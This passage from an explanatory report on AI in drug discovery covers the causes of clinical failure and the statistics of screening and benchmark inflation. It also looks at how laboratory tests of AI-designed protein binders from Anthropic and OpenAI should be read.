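The target may be wrong. The drug blocks the protein as intended, but the protein does not drive the disease in people, or other processes make up for its loss, so improving the molecule would not help.

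A drug can also fail because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue. A molecule can reach a high concentration in the blood but barely enter a tumour or the brain, and side effects may rule out a higher dose. In that case, the target could be sound and a better molecule might work. Deep Phenotype cites Sun and colleagues (2022), who argue that this problem explains a meaningful share of efficacy failures, though they give case studies and don't estimate the share.

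A drug may also fail because its trial was too small, used the wrong dose or enrolled the wrong patients. Suppose 40% of patients improve on a drug and 25% on a placebo. A trial with 150 patients in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 75 in each group, the chance is only about 51%, so the trial would miss a useful drug almost half the time. Trials often recruit fewer patients than planned. Of 114 trials that two UK agencies funded and that recruited between 1994 and 2002, only 31% met their original recruitment target. Deep Phenotype argues that a company will usually redesign and repeat a trial that recruited too few patients, so flawed trials delay more programmes than they end. That is plausible for a large company but less so for a small one that can fund only one trial.

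Failure statistics seldom distinguish these causes. To tell whether the target was wrong or there was too little drug, researchers need to know whether the drug reached the diseased tissue and acted on its target there. Brain and lung samples are harder to take than blood, and nobody collects tissue measurements systematically. Pivotal trial results are also often missing from peer-reviewed journals, where Hwang and colleagues found them for only 138 of the 344 failed drugs. For the others, an analyst may have little more than a brief statement from the company, which has reasons to prefer some explanations to others.

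A drug can fail even when its target is a good one. Pfizer's PF-04531083, a painkiller that blocks the NaV1.8 channel, failed in Phase 2, but suzetrigine later succeeded by blocking the same channel. The earlier failure probably had more to do with the molecule, the dose or the trial than with the target. No drug that blocks the related channel NaV1.7 has yet succeeded, so whether it is a good target remains unresolved.

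A 2026 dispute concerned the same ambiguity. Filipova and colleagues found that biological reasons, mainly efficacy and safety, accounted for about 77% of reported failures across 36 datasets. They argued that animal tests predict human results poorly. Several of them work for groups that oppose animal testing or companies that develop alternatives, though they registered their methods in advance. Groenen replied that efficacy failures come largely from human decisions, such as choosing targets with too little evidence. Filipova and colleagues then acknowledged that they had counted the reasons companies reported and had not identified underlying causes. They also said that the studies Groenen cites, including the one by Hwang and colleagues, do not show that human decisions are the main cause. Neither side can show how much each cause contributes from the available data.

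### What has raised success rates

If wrong targets cause many failures, better evidence about targets should help, and human genetics is the best-documented example. A target has genetic support if people with natural variants of its gene have more or less of a disease. For example, people with overactive NaV1.8 are prone to nerve pain. According to Deep Phenotype, Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. The figure was 3.7 when the evidence came from Mendelian diseases, which are caused by variants in a single gene.

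Estimating one drug's chance of failure requires converting the 2.6-fold ratio between success rates with and without genetic support into a rate. Suppose a tenth of programmes have genetic support and the average success rate is 6.7%. If u is the success rate without support, then 0.9u + 0.1 × 2.6u = 6.7%, so u is 5.8% and the rate with support is 15%. A genetically supported drug entering Phase 1 would therefore still fail about 85% of the time.

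The comparison is also observational. Genetic support may be more common in diseases that are better understood or easier to run trials in, which may explain part of the advantage. Deep Phenotype also notes that about two-thirds of the drugs the FDA approved in 2021 had genetic support, but estimating the benefit also requires the corresponding share among drugs that failed.

Choosing patients more carefully may also help. Wong and colleagues estimate an overall success rate of 10.3% for programmes that selected trial patients using a biomarker, such as a gene mutation in a tumour, compared with 5.5% for those that did not. But drugs with a suitable biomarker may be better understood to begin with.

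After reviewing its projects from 2005 to 2010, AstraZeneca adopted a framework called the 5Rs, for the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. Project teams had to show, for example, that a drug reached the relevant tissue and that the target mattered in human disease. The share of candidates that got from nomination to the end of Phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The company said its projects then rarely failed for safety reasons or because the drug did not act on its target, and that the main remaining cause of failure was a wrong hypothesis about the disease. That fits the idea that choosing the target is the hardest part, but this is the company's own interpretation, and its papers do not break down the remaining failures.

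The rise is large but hard to interpret. AstraZeneca changed its target selection, dose modelling, biomarkers, patient selection and safety testing together, so nobody can say which change mattered. It had no comparison group of projects run the old way. The 4% starting point was low, and an unusually bad period is likely to be followed by a better one even without reform. A company can also raise its success rate by dropping risky projects. Chancellor warns that an industry that backed only likely successes would end up making slight variations on existing drugs.

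The later period was also short. Deep Phenotype cites a standard model of development times in which a candidate needs 12 months of preclinical work and 78 months of trials to finish Phase 3. A typical candidate nominated in January 2012 would not have finished until mid-2019. The 19% must therefore combine results from different projects at different stages, including some that AstraZeneca had chosen before the reform. Filipova and colleagues count only 102 candidates in this period, so a few projects could have changed the rate by several percentage points.

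*Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* reports that Pfizer's Phase 2 success rate also rose, from 19% to 53%, after the company began using biomarkers to guide its trials. Like the AstraZeneca figure, this compares one company with its own past. The AstraZeneca figure covers nomination through the end of Phase 3, and the Pfizer figure covers only Phase 2, so neither is directly comparable to the 6.7% success rate from Phase 1 to approval.

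## Calculating what a model's prediction is worth

A model's error rate and the rarity of good candidates both affect how far its prediction about a candidate should move a reader's estimate from the base rate. When good candidates are rare, a model with high accuracy can still be wrong about most of the candidates it recommends.

### From error rates to the share of true positives

Suppose a model flags the molecules in a library that it predicts will bind a target. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of true binders that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of non-binders that it flags by mistake. If a fraction p of the library binds, correct flags make up ps of the library and mistaken flags make up (1 − p)f, so

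share of flagged molecules that bind = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The table applies this formula to a model with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, at two base rates.

| | 1 in 100 binds | 1 in 10,000 binds |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules screened | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True binders | 100 | 100 |
| Binders flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Non-binders flagged | 495 | 49,995 |
| Share of flagged molecules that bind | 13.9% | 0.16% |

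With the same model, about one in 7 flagged molecules binds in the first library, but only one in 626 does in the second. For half of the molecules it flags in the second library to bind, its false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.008%, or one mistake per 12,500 non-binders.

Overall accuracy, the share of all molecules that a model classifies correctly, does not show this problem. In the first library the model is about 95% accurate, but a rule that rejected every molecule would be 99% accurate even though it would find nothing.

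The same calculation is quicker in odds. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that a molecule binds are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by s/f, which is 16 here, giving 16 to 99, or a probability of 13.9%. A flag from a second test with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 16 again and raise the probability to 72%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. That is unlikely for two models trained on the same data.

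### Why the top-ranked candidate tends to disappoint

Many models give each candidate a score, and the laboratory makes the highest-scoring ones. If 1,000 molecules all bound equally well, their scores would still differ because of the model's errors, and the top-ranked molecule would be the one the model overestimated most. In a real library the molecules also differ in quality, but choosing the highest scores still favours candidates the model has overestimated.

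To calculate the size of this selection error, measure quality Q and score S in standard deviations from their averages. Assume that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that their correlation is ρ. Then

S = ρQ + √(1 − ρ²) E,

where E is an error unrelated to quality. A candidate with score S has an expected quality of ρS, so the top-ranked of N candidates has an expected quality of ρ × m(N), where m(N) is the average size of the largest of N random draws from the bell curve.

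For 1,000 candidates, m(N) is 3.24. At a correlation of 0.3, the top pick's expected quality is therefore 0.97. That is better than about 83% of the library, but far below the best molecule in it. Quality accounts for only 0.29 (0.3 × 0.97) of the 3.24 points in the top score, and error accounts for the other 2.95.

| Candidates scored | m(N) | Expected quality of top pick, ρ = 0.3 | Expected quality of top pick, ρ = 0.45 |
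|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.73 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.32 | 1.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.19 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to a million at a correlation of 0.3 raises the expected quality of the top pick from 0.97 to 1.46. Raising the correlation to 0.45 with 1,000 candidates gives the same result. Either change raises the chance that the top pick is in the best 1% of the library from about 8% to 17% or 18%. Each tenfold increase in candidates raises expected quality by less than the one before.

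### Screening more candidates or predicting them better

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used a similar model to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists had learned to make and test molecules many times faster. Their explanation centres on predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between a test's results and the outcome that matters, ultimately the drug's approval.

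In their model, a candidate advances if its test result exceeds one threshold, and it is good if its eventual outcome exceeds another. A laboratory that screens more candidates can set a stricter threshold for advancing. The table shows the share of advancing candidates that are good, calculated from their equations, when 1% of all candidates are good.

| Correlation | Top 1 in 1,000 advances | Top 1 in 10,000 advances | Top 1 in 1,000,000 advances |
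|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 57% |

At a correlation of 0.4, selecting the top 1 in 1,000 candidates gives a share of 14%. Screening ten times as many candidates raises the share to 21%, while increasing the correlation by 0.1 instead raises it to 23%. Scannell and Bosley found that a 0.1 change in correlation had a larger effect than a tenfold change in volume across much of the range they examined. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise. When the correlation is only 0.1, even screening a thousand times as many candidates achieves almost nothing.

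Adding more tests does not easily make up for weak ones. In one set of calculations, a tenth of the starting candidates are good and a tenth would pass each test. Finding each good candidate then takes 14 starting candidates with a single test that has a 0.9 correlation with the outcome, 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6. The single test also gives the highest share of good candidates among those that pass. Adding a second test can even lower that share if its results correlate strongly with the first test's but only weakly with the outcome.

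The paper also hypothesizes that the tests still in use have become worse on average over time, because once researchers have a test that predicts patients' responses well, they find effective drugs and move on to other diseases. That would explain why faster screening did not lower costs, but the calculations show only that the explanation is possible.

The main limit is that hardly anyone knows the predictive validity of a real test. Measuring it would mean giving people large numbers of drug candidates, including bad ones, and Scannell and Bosley concede that estimates will be educated guesses at best. Their quantitative results apply to early research, where few candidates are good, but not to late trials. When they replaced the bell curve with other distributions, the results were often, but not always, similar.

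For AI, it also matters that the model assumes the correlation is equally reliable at the extreme top of the list, where very large screens find their picks. If the highest scores mostly come from flaws in the scoring method, screening more molecules could make the picks worse. The comparison also leaves out the money and time each improvement takes. Ten times more computing may be easy to buy, while raising a correlation by 0.1 may take years of laboratory work.

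### How benchmarks flatter models

Developers seldom know how well a score predicts clinical results, so they usually report performance on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers. A model can do well on a benchmark by memorizing training examples that resemble the test cases. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) examined models that score how well a molecule fits a protein, and found that they did substantially better on CASF, a standard benchmark, than on proteins absent from training. Even a little data on the new protein narrowed the gap.

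A benchmark of unfamiliar molecules can still overstate a model's accuracy if the proteins are familiar. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that some models predicted binding strength more accurately for protein families that were well represented in the training data, but no more accurately for molecules that resembled those in the data.

A benchmark also needs molecules that do not bind. Researchers seldom publish their failures, so benchmark designers often add decoys, which are molecules they presume to be inactive. If the decoys differ from the binders in some obvious way, a model can separate the two groups without learning anything about binding. Bender and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, give an example from a dataset of bitter and non-bitter compounds, in which the features most characteristic of bitterness were pieces of sugar rings. Many natural products are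 bitter and many carry sugars, so the sugar is not enough to explain the taste.

Easy decoys in a benchmark can greatly inflate the share of a model's flags that are correct. For example, a model with 80% sensitivity might flag 1% of easy decoys but 20% of the more plausible non-binders in a working library. If 1% of the compounds in each set are binders, 45% of its flags would be correct on the benchmark and 4% in the library.

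Most benchmarks are also retrospective, meaning the answers exist before the developers finish the model. Developers can then try many versions and report the best, so selection error affects the choice of model as well as the choice of molecules. If 20 versions were each right half the time and erred independently, the best would score about 61% on a 76-case benchmark by luck. The effect is usually smaller because real versions share many errors. A prospective test avoids this problem because the developers fix their predictions before anyone knows the outcome.

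An average over a whole ranking can also hide how well a model picks its top candidates. One common average is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen binder ranks above a randomly chosen non-binder, with 0.5 equal to guessing. For example, two models might each rank 10,000 molecules, 100 of which bind. Model A puts 20 binders at the top and scatters the other 80 at random. Model B scatters all 100 at random through the top 8,000. Both have an AUC of about 0.6, but a laboratory that tests the top 100 molecules would find about 21 binders with model A and one with model B. Model B would be better for discarding the lowest-ranked fifth of a library, because it puts no binders there. Similarly, a model with a small average error in crystal energy can still classify many unstable crystals as stable.

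### Predicting how unfamiliar molecules bind

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, measured how much such familiarity matters. Co-folding models predict a protein's shape and the position of a ligand on it together. The team tested four of them, AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, on their benchmark Runs N' Poses, which contains 2,600 complexes released after the models' training data ended in September 2021. A prediction counted as correct if it placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position and accurately reproduced its contacts with the protein.

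They gave each complex a similarity score from 0 to 100, based on how closely its pocket and the ligand's position in it matched the nearest training example. All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. The unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder, since ordinary docking software did about equally well across the similarity range when given the protein's true shape. For the most familiar complexes, copying the ligand's position from the nearest training example came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy. The team concluded that the models largely memorise ligand positions.

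Researchers keep publishing close relatives of old structures, so newer structures are not necessarily unfamiliar tests. About 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses scored above 50 for similarity, although every complex postdates the training data. In PoseBusters, an earlier benchmark on which such models had done well, 87% of the complexes scored above 50. Even with more than 25,000 additional training structures, Boltz-2 was not discernibly better than Boltz-1 on unfamiliar complexes.

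The models' own confidence scores were of limited help. Each model produced 25 predictions per complex, and the one it ranked first was usually not much better than one picked at random. The team also used confidence to separate right from wrong predictions across complexes. In test sets with equal numbers of each, classifications based on Boltz-1's scores were correct 70% to 90% of the time, and those based on the other models' scores less than 75%. An accepted prediction is less likely to be right when most predictions are wrong. If a confidence cutoff accepts 75% of right predictions and 25% of wrong ones, but only 20% of all predictions are right, then 43% of the accepted ones are right.

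A correct position may also be less useful than it sounds. *Pearl* (2025), which describes another co-folding model, reports that many predictions within 2 ångströms miss critical interactions between ligand and protein, which limits their use for predicting potency or suggesting new compounds. Walters reviewed results for Pearl and an early version of OpenFold3 in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For* and found that they too performed poorly on complexes unlike their training data.

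### What outsiders could check about IsoDDE

In February 2026, Google DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, announced its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE. The company says IsoDDE handles unfamiliar cases far better than AlphaFold 3, more than doubling its accuracy on the hardest cases in Runs N' Poses. It also claims that IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than physics-based simulation and finds binding pockets from a protein's sequence alone (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The trade article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* takes these figures from the company's technical report.

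| Task | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ligand position, least familiar complexes | Success rate | 50% | 23.3% (AlphaFold 3) |
| Binding strength, FEP+ 4 benchmark | Correlation | 0.85 | 0.78 (FEP+ simulation) |
| Binding strength, OpenFE benchmark | Correlation | 0.73 | 0.72 (FEP+ simulation) |
| Binding strength, CASP16 benchmark | Correlation | 0.75 | 0.65 (next best method) |
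| Pockets | Precision-recall score (1 is perfect) | 0.75 | 0.51 (P2Rank) |
| Hidden pockets, which open only when a ligand binds | Precision-recall score (1 is perfect) | 0.17 | 0.10 (P2Rank) |

IsoDDE has a clear advantage over simulation on one benchmark and a negligible one on another. It still gets half of its predictions wrong for the least familiar complexes. The filtered public version on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page has only 76 complexes in that category. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points for a 50% success rate and about 10 for a 23.3% rate. IsoDDE's lead is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the true improvement could be well below or well above twofold.

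Anyone can inspect the benchmark, but outsiders cannot run IsoDDE on it. Morehead's *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* calls the results compelling but notes that third parties cannot verify them and that the company had not discussed laboratory validation of the new model. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who develops open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance but added that "we know nothing of the details", according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

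The missing details include the training data. Runs N' Poses measures how familiar a complex is by comparing it with public structures, so a complex that looks unfamiliar could closely resemble one in a company's private collection. Diego del Alamo of Takeda said that outsiders do not know how much private data contributed to IsoDDE's performance. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because Corso's team is making gains with public data.

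Isomorphic also reports that IsoDDE located a hidden pocket on the protein cereblon. Experimenters had recently discovered the pocket, so this was a retrospective test on a chosen example. Existing benchmarks predated the newer models' training cutoffs, so other researchers lacked an open one for testing claims about finding pockets until *zPocket* (2026) introduced one in October. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in November, when it raised $5 billion, but had yet to take a drug into clinical trials.

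### Why a ligand is not a drug

Bender and colleagues distinguish discovering ligands from discovering drugs, since binding is only one of the properties a drug needs. Shaywitz, a co-author, explains that AI work focuses on ligands because labelled data are plentiful there, although the group's modelling suggests that improving success in Phase 2 would matter more.

This limits the value of better binding predictions. Suppose that binding strength has a correlation of 0.3 with a molecule's eventual worth as a drug, and that a model's score is informative about that worth only through binding. The score's correlation with worth is then the product of the two correlations. A model that predicts binding with a correlation of 0.78 reaches 0.23, one at 0.85 reaches 0.26, and a perfect one reaches 0.30. With 1,000 candidates, the top pick's expected quality would be 0.76, 0.83 and 0.97 respectively.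 Further improvement would require better evidence about something other than binding.

Published binding data can also combine results from tests that measure different things. *Gaps between medical biology and AI drug discovery* (Yin, Fu and Wang, 2025) compares two laboratory tests behind published values of Ki, a standard measure of binding, for the same receptor. One measured how well a compound displaced a radioactive molecule from pieces of cell membrane. The other measured whether it stopped human white blood cells from becoming active, which also depends on other processes in the cell. A model trained on both sets of values as if they were equivalent learns from a mixture of binding and its biological effects.

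Bender and colleagues also distinguish validating a model from validating the process that uses it. The first compares the model's predictions with known answers, and the second tests whether people make better decisions with the model than without it. As Shaywitz puts it, the test is whether the model changes which experiment a team runs, which compound it advances or which weak project it stops. A model that recommends the same 100 molecules the chemists would have chosen may be highly accurate, but it hasn't improved their selection.

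A team could validate the process by letting the model choose half of the molecules and having chemists choose the other half by their usual method. Colleagues would then test all the molecules without knowing how each was chosen. The team could also compare whole projects run with and without the model, which would be closer to the decisions that matter but far slower and more expensive.

### What an imperfect ranking saves

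A model that is cheap to run can save money even when most of the molecules it flags do not bind. If making and testing a molecule costs $1,000 and 1% of a library binds, random testing costs $100,000 per binder. Testing only the molecules flagged by the model with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate lowers the cost to about $7,200, although 86% of them do not bind. If only 1 in 10,000 molecules binds, the cost falls from $10 million to about $626,000. The model misses a fifth of the binders, but a laboratory that needs only a few good starting points can accept that.

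If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the true values, the 100 candidates it ranks highest out of a million would include about 12 from the best 1% of the library, compared with one in a random 100. The top-ranked candidate will probably disappoint, so the laboratory should test a batch.

These savings are largest when the alternative is random choice, which few laboratories use. If chemists' existing methods find binders 5% of the time, raising the rate to 14% cuts the number of tests per binder from 20 to about 7. That reduction is still useful, but much smaller than the drop from 100 to 7.

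The savings also come from early laboratory tests, which cost much less than clinical trials. Their value to a project depends on its main obstacle. Better binding predictions could directly address selectivity, the main difficulty for zasocitinib, but would do little for a project with the wrong target.

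## Testing AI-designed molecules in the laboratory

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 27% of the small proteins its Claude models had designed bound their targets. Three months later OpenAI reported 11% for its GPT-6.2 model. The two rates can't be used to judge which model designs better proteins, because the targets, the rules for counting a hit and the help from other software all differed. Readers need these details to interpret any hit rate.

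### The steps of a sound test

The Anthropic study is a useful example because the company released the measurements, including those for designs that failed. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes giving Claude a 16,000-word guide to designing binders, which are proteins made to stick to a chosen target. For each target, Claude decided where the binder should attach, ran open-source design programs and returned 30 ranked designs. Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. On the 15 targets that gave usable data, 354 of 1,320 designs bound to their target.

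Researchers should write down which candidates they will test, and what will count as a hit, before results arrive. Otherwise they can quietly drop failures or loosen the definition of a hit. Anthropic followed Claude's ranking exactly when choosing which designs to order, and shuffled them so that the laboratories did not know which model had produced a design or how highly it had ranked it. The top-ranked designs bound 49% of the time, which is good evidence that the ranking was informative. The threshold for a hit was less secure, because the rule for combining the two laboratories' results was set after both had reported. This probably made little difference, since Adaptyv's own classification gives 336 binders instead of 354.

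**A test needs a comparison arm** to show whether the software did better than the alternative. The pharmaphorum headline *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* makes a claim that the study did not test. Shanehsazzadeh ran no matched campaign by human experts and does not claim that Claude would beat them. The closest comparison was with a protein that had won an open competition to bind RBX1, part of the cell's machinery for disposing of proteins. Adaptyv measured it alongside Claude's designs. Claude's best design bound at 3.9 nanomolar and the winner at 45 (lower is tighter). The competition had measured the winner at 26, so even one laboratory's results can shift nearly twofold between runs.

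The comparison also has to isolate the effect of whatever is credited with the result. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, attributes Claude's success mainly to ESMFold2, a new model for scoring designs. Claude's instructions to use it came from the human-written guide. Experts given the same scoring model and computing budget might have done as well.

Designed molecules need to be made and checked, because a design may not fold, and a vial of a small molecule may contain the wrong compound or a degraded one. Without this check, a chemical mix-up can look like a discovery, and a manufacturing failure can look like a failure to bind. Adaptyv could not produce 61 of the 1,296 designs for which it returned results. The hit rate is 25.9% if those 61 count as failures and 27.2% if they are left out. The gap would be much wider for a method whose designs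 often failed to fold. In *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, Wilke quotes Adaptyv's remark that producing 95% of designs would have been an impressive headline three years earlier.

The target needs checking too. A sixteenth target, the mature form of the muscle protein GDF-8, clumped in both laboratories. Shanehsazzadeh reasonably excluded all 120 designs against it, since the test could not have shown whether they bound. Counting them as failures would have lowered the overall hit rate to 24.6%.

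**Measure binding at several concentrations.** Both laboratories mainly used surface plasmon resonance, which detects the target optically as it collects on a surface coated with the design. The result is the dissociation constant, K_D, the concentration of target at which half the binding sites are occupied. At concentration C,

share of sites occupied = C / (C + K_D).

At a concentration of 1,000 nanomolar, a design with a K_D of 1 nanomolar has 99.9% of its sites occupied and a design with a K_D of 10 nanomolar has 99%, so a single test at that concentration barely separates them. At 10 nanomolar, occupancy is 91% and 50%, respectively.

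The hit rate depends heavily on the cutoff. The 354 binders make up 27% of Claude's designs, but only 194 (15% of designs) had a K_D below 100 nanomolar, 90 (7%) below 10, and 42 (3%) below 1. For 100 of the 354, the target consisted of several linked units that could bind two copies of the design at once, which makes binding look tighter than it is.

Some assay signals are artefacts, produced without the binding the assay is meant to detect. One of Claude's designs against a Nipah virus protein produced binding curves that passed Twist's quality check. But the signal rose in rectangular steps, and the same steps appeared with CLEC12A, an unrelated protein. A change in the fluid's optical properties caused the steps. Even real binding may not be specific to the target. NVIDIA reports that its Proteina-Complexa design model produced off-target hits for all 127 targets in one screen. Some small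 molecules also give false positives because they form clumps that inhibit proteins indiscriminately, or because they fluoresce at the wavelength the instrument reads.

Designed proteins also need testing for function in cells, because a protein can bind tightly to a part of the target that has no bearing on the disease. Anthropic tested none of its designs for function. After a competition to bind EGFR, a receptor involved in cancer, Adaptyv Bio measured whether the entries stopped the receptor's natural partner from attaching, but that test used isolated proteins. NVIDIA lists a stronger result, a binder that blocked myostatin's signals in cells. Myostatin is a protein that limits muscle growth. According to Decoding Bio's *BioByte 166*, two executives at Xaira Therapeutics have proposed judging designs by their progress towards tight-binding, drug-like and functional molecules, not by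 hit rates alone.

**Repeating a test in another laboratory can reveal uncertain results.** Adaptyv and Twist used different test formats and agreed on whether a design bound for 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Because most designs did not bind, two laboratories with the same overall hit rates would have agreed on about 62% by chance. Their agreement was good, at about 71% of the possible improvement over chance, (0.89 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62). But they disagreed on 136 designs, and a study with one laboratory would not have revealed that uncertainty.

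The design process also needs repeating. Twelve of 90 designs from Claude Opus 4.8 bound TNFα, an inflammatory protein, compared with none of 60 from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran each type of design campaign once, so luck could explain the difference. The 12 binders are also variations on four shapes, and eight share the same one.

### Why hit rates from different studies do not compare

A method's success rate can vary widely between targets. For three of Anthropic's easiest targets, 175 of 270 designs bound their target (65%), compared with 4 of 210 (2%) for its three hardest. Open competitions, in which many teams design proteins against one target, show a similar spread. The table compares Claude's results with the competition entries that teams designed from scratch, all measured at Adaptyv.

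| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| GDF-8, inactive form | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Comparing within a row removes much of the effect of target difficulty. Claude has a clear lead in the first four rows, and chance could explain the differences in the last two. The comparison is still uneven because results from four of the competitions were on Claude's reading list, and the teams, many of them amateurs, had different budgets. According to Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, the campaigns that handled many targets at once used 12,500 hours of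 computing on high-end chips.

Testing more designs also lowers the hit rate (the share of designs that bind) but raises the share of targets with at least one binder. Shanehsazzadeh analysed 41 of Claude's ranked lists, each covering one target in one campaign. Testing only the first design on each list gives a hit rate of 49% and finds a binder in 20 lists. Testing all 30 designs on each list lowers the hit rate to 28% but finds a binder in 36 lists. A company can therefore advertise a high hit rate by testing few designs or a high share of targets with binders by testing many, and a large enough screen will find a binder for almost any target.

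Selecting designs before laboratory testing has a similar effect. The EGFR competition ran for two rounds in 2024 and drew more than 1,800 designs, of which Adaptyv tested 601, according to *Crowdsourced Protein Design*. The hit rate among those 601 is weak evidence about the other 1,200 or so. Entrants could also improve a known binder instead of starting from scratch. The best improved binder had a K_D of 1.21 nanomolar, against 82 nanomolar for the best new one (a lower K_D means tighter binding). Cradle, whose entry won, reports in *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity* that only two of the 400 designs tested in the second round bound more tightly than cetuximab, an antibody already on the market, which is a hit rate of 0.5% by that standard.

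### What OpenAI's 11% measures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, claims that a general-purpose model can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 proposed three-dimensional shapes for small binders, and a partner company, Onava, tested 322 designs. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that 35 of them (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

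More than half of those 35 hits were for one target, IL-17A. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 18 hits for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. If Onava tested about 64 designs per target, the hit rate was 28% for IL-17A and under 7% for the other four combined.

Specialised biology models generated the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and selected which designs to test, so the 10.9% success rate is for the combination. To isolate GPT-6.2's contribution, OpenAI could have run shapes from another source through the same specialised models and tested both sets together. 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two rates come from separate experiments with partly different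 targets, so the comparison is weak evidence that GPT-6.2 is worse.

OpenAI's antibody results look far better, but its model started from antibodies that already worked, which is easier than designing them from scratch. The model rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies with a single binding region, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound. It also redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs, and 179 of 272 versions (66%) still bound. For antibodies designed from scratch, Chai Discovery reported a 16% hit rate in 2025. It tested up to 20 designs against each of 52 targets, and about half of the targets yielded at least one hit.

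Other figures in the OpenAI work come from computer evaluation, with no laboratory testing. One is a 43.7% success rate at building a protein around a fixed fragment, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. In the terms used for drugs, these designs are still at the "predicted" stage.

### Small molecules under blind conditions

The CACHE challenges apply much of this procedure to small molecules. The organisers choose a protein, computational teams submit molecules they predict will bind it, and the organisers buy and test those molecules. Each challenge is therefore a prospective test, with the same target and threshold for every team.

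The first challenge used a part of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease, for which no one had published a binding molecule. Twenty-three teams submitted 1,955 molecules. In the organisers' 2024 account, 73 (3.7%) bound with a K_D below 150 micromolar in the first test. The teams then proposed close relatives of those hits, and only seven chemical families showed binding in two different kinds of assay. Their K_D values ranged from 18 to 140 micromolar, which is weak binding even for an early hit. Methods that used machine learning did about as well as docking an entire library.

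CACHE's 3.7% and Anthropic's 27% are barely comparable because CACHE's threshold counted much weaker binding as a hit. At 1 micromolar, the highest target concentration in Anthropic's tests, a molecule with a K_D of 150 micromolar would have under 1% of its sites occupied, so almost every CACHE hit would have counted as a failure. The tasks also differ, since small molecules have less surface with which to bind a protein.

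DrugReflector predicts a compound's effect on cells rather than its binding to a protein. It is used to find phenotypic hits, which are compounds that produce a desired change in cells whether or not anyone knows which protein they act on. The model bases its predictions on data about how compounds alter gene activity in cells. *Active learning framework leveraging transcriptomics identifies modulators of disease phenotypes*, the paper that introduced it, reports a 13- to 17-fold rise in hit rate across two projects on blood cells. The hit rate doubled again when the team used laboratory results to refine the pattern of gene activity it was looking for.

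The DrugReflector paper's abstract reports a 13-fold rise in hit rate but gives neither the two rates nor the comparison used. The rise could be from 0.5% to 6.5%, or from 5% to 65%. If the baseline was a library screened at random, the result shows that the model is much better than chance, but not that it beats biologists choosing compounds from what they know about blood cells. According to the abstract, DrugReflector also outperformed leading models, but on a benchmark of known answers. The approach's great strength is that its hits have already had an effect in living cells. However, a compound can change cells by poisoning them slightly, and finding the protein responsible may take years.

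### Hypotheses from AI agents

A language-model agent usually proposes an idea about a disease and an existing drug to match, so novelty is a larger part of the claim. Jedlička notes that experts still oversee both FutureHouse's Robin and Google's Co-Scientist.

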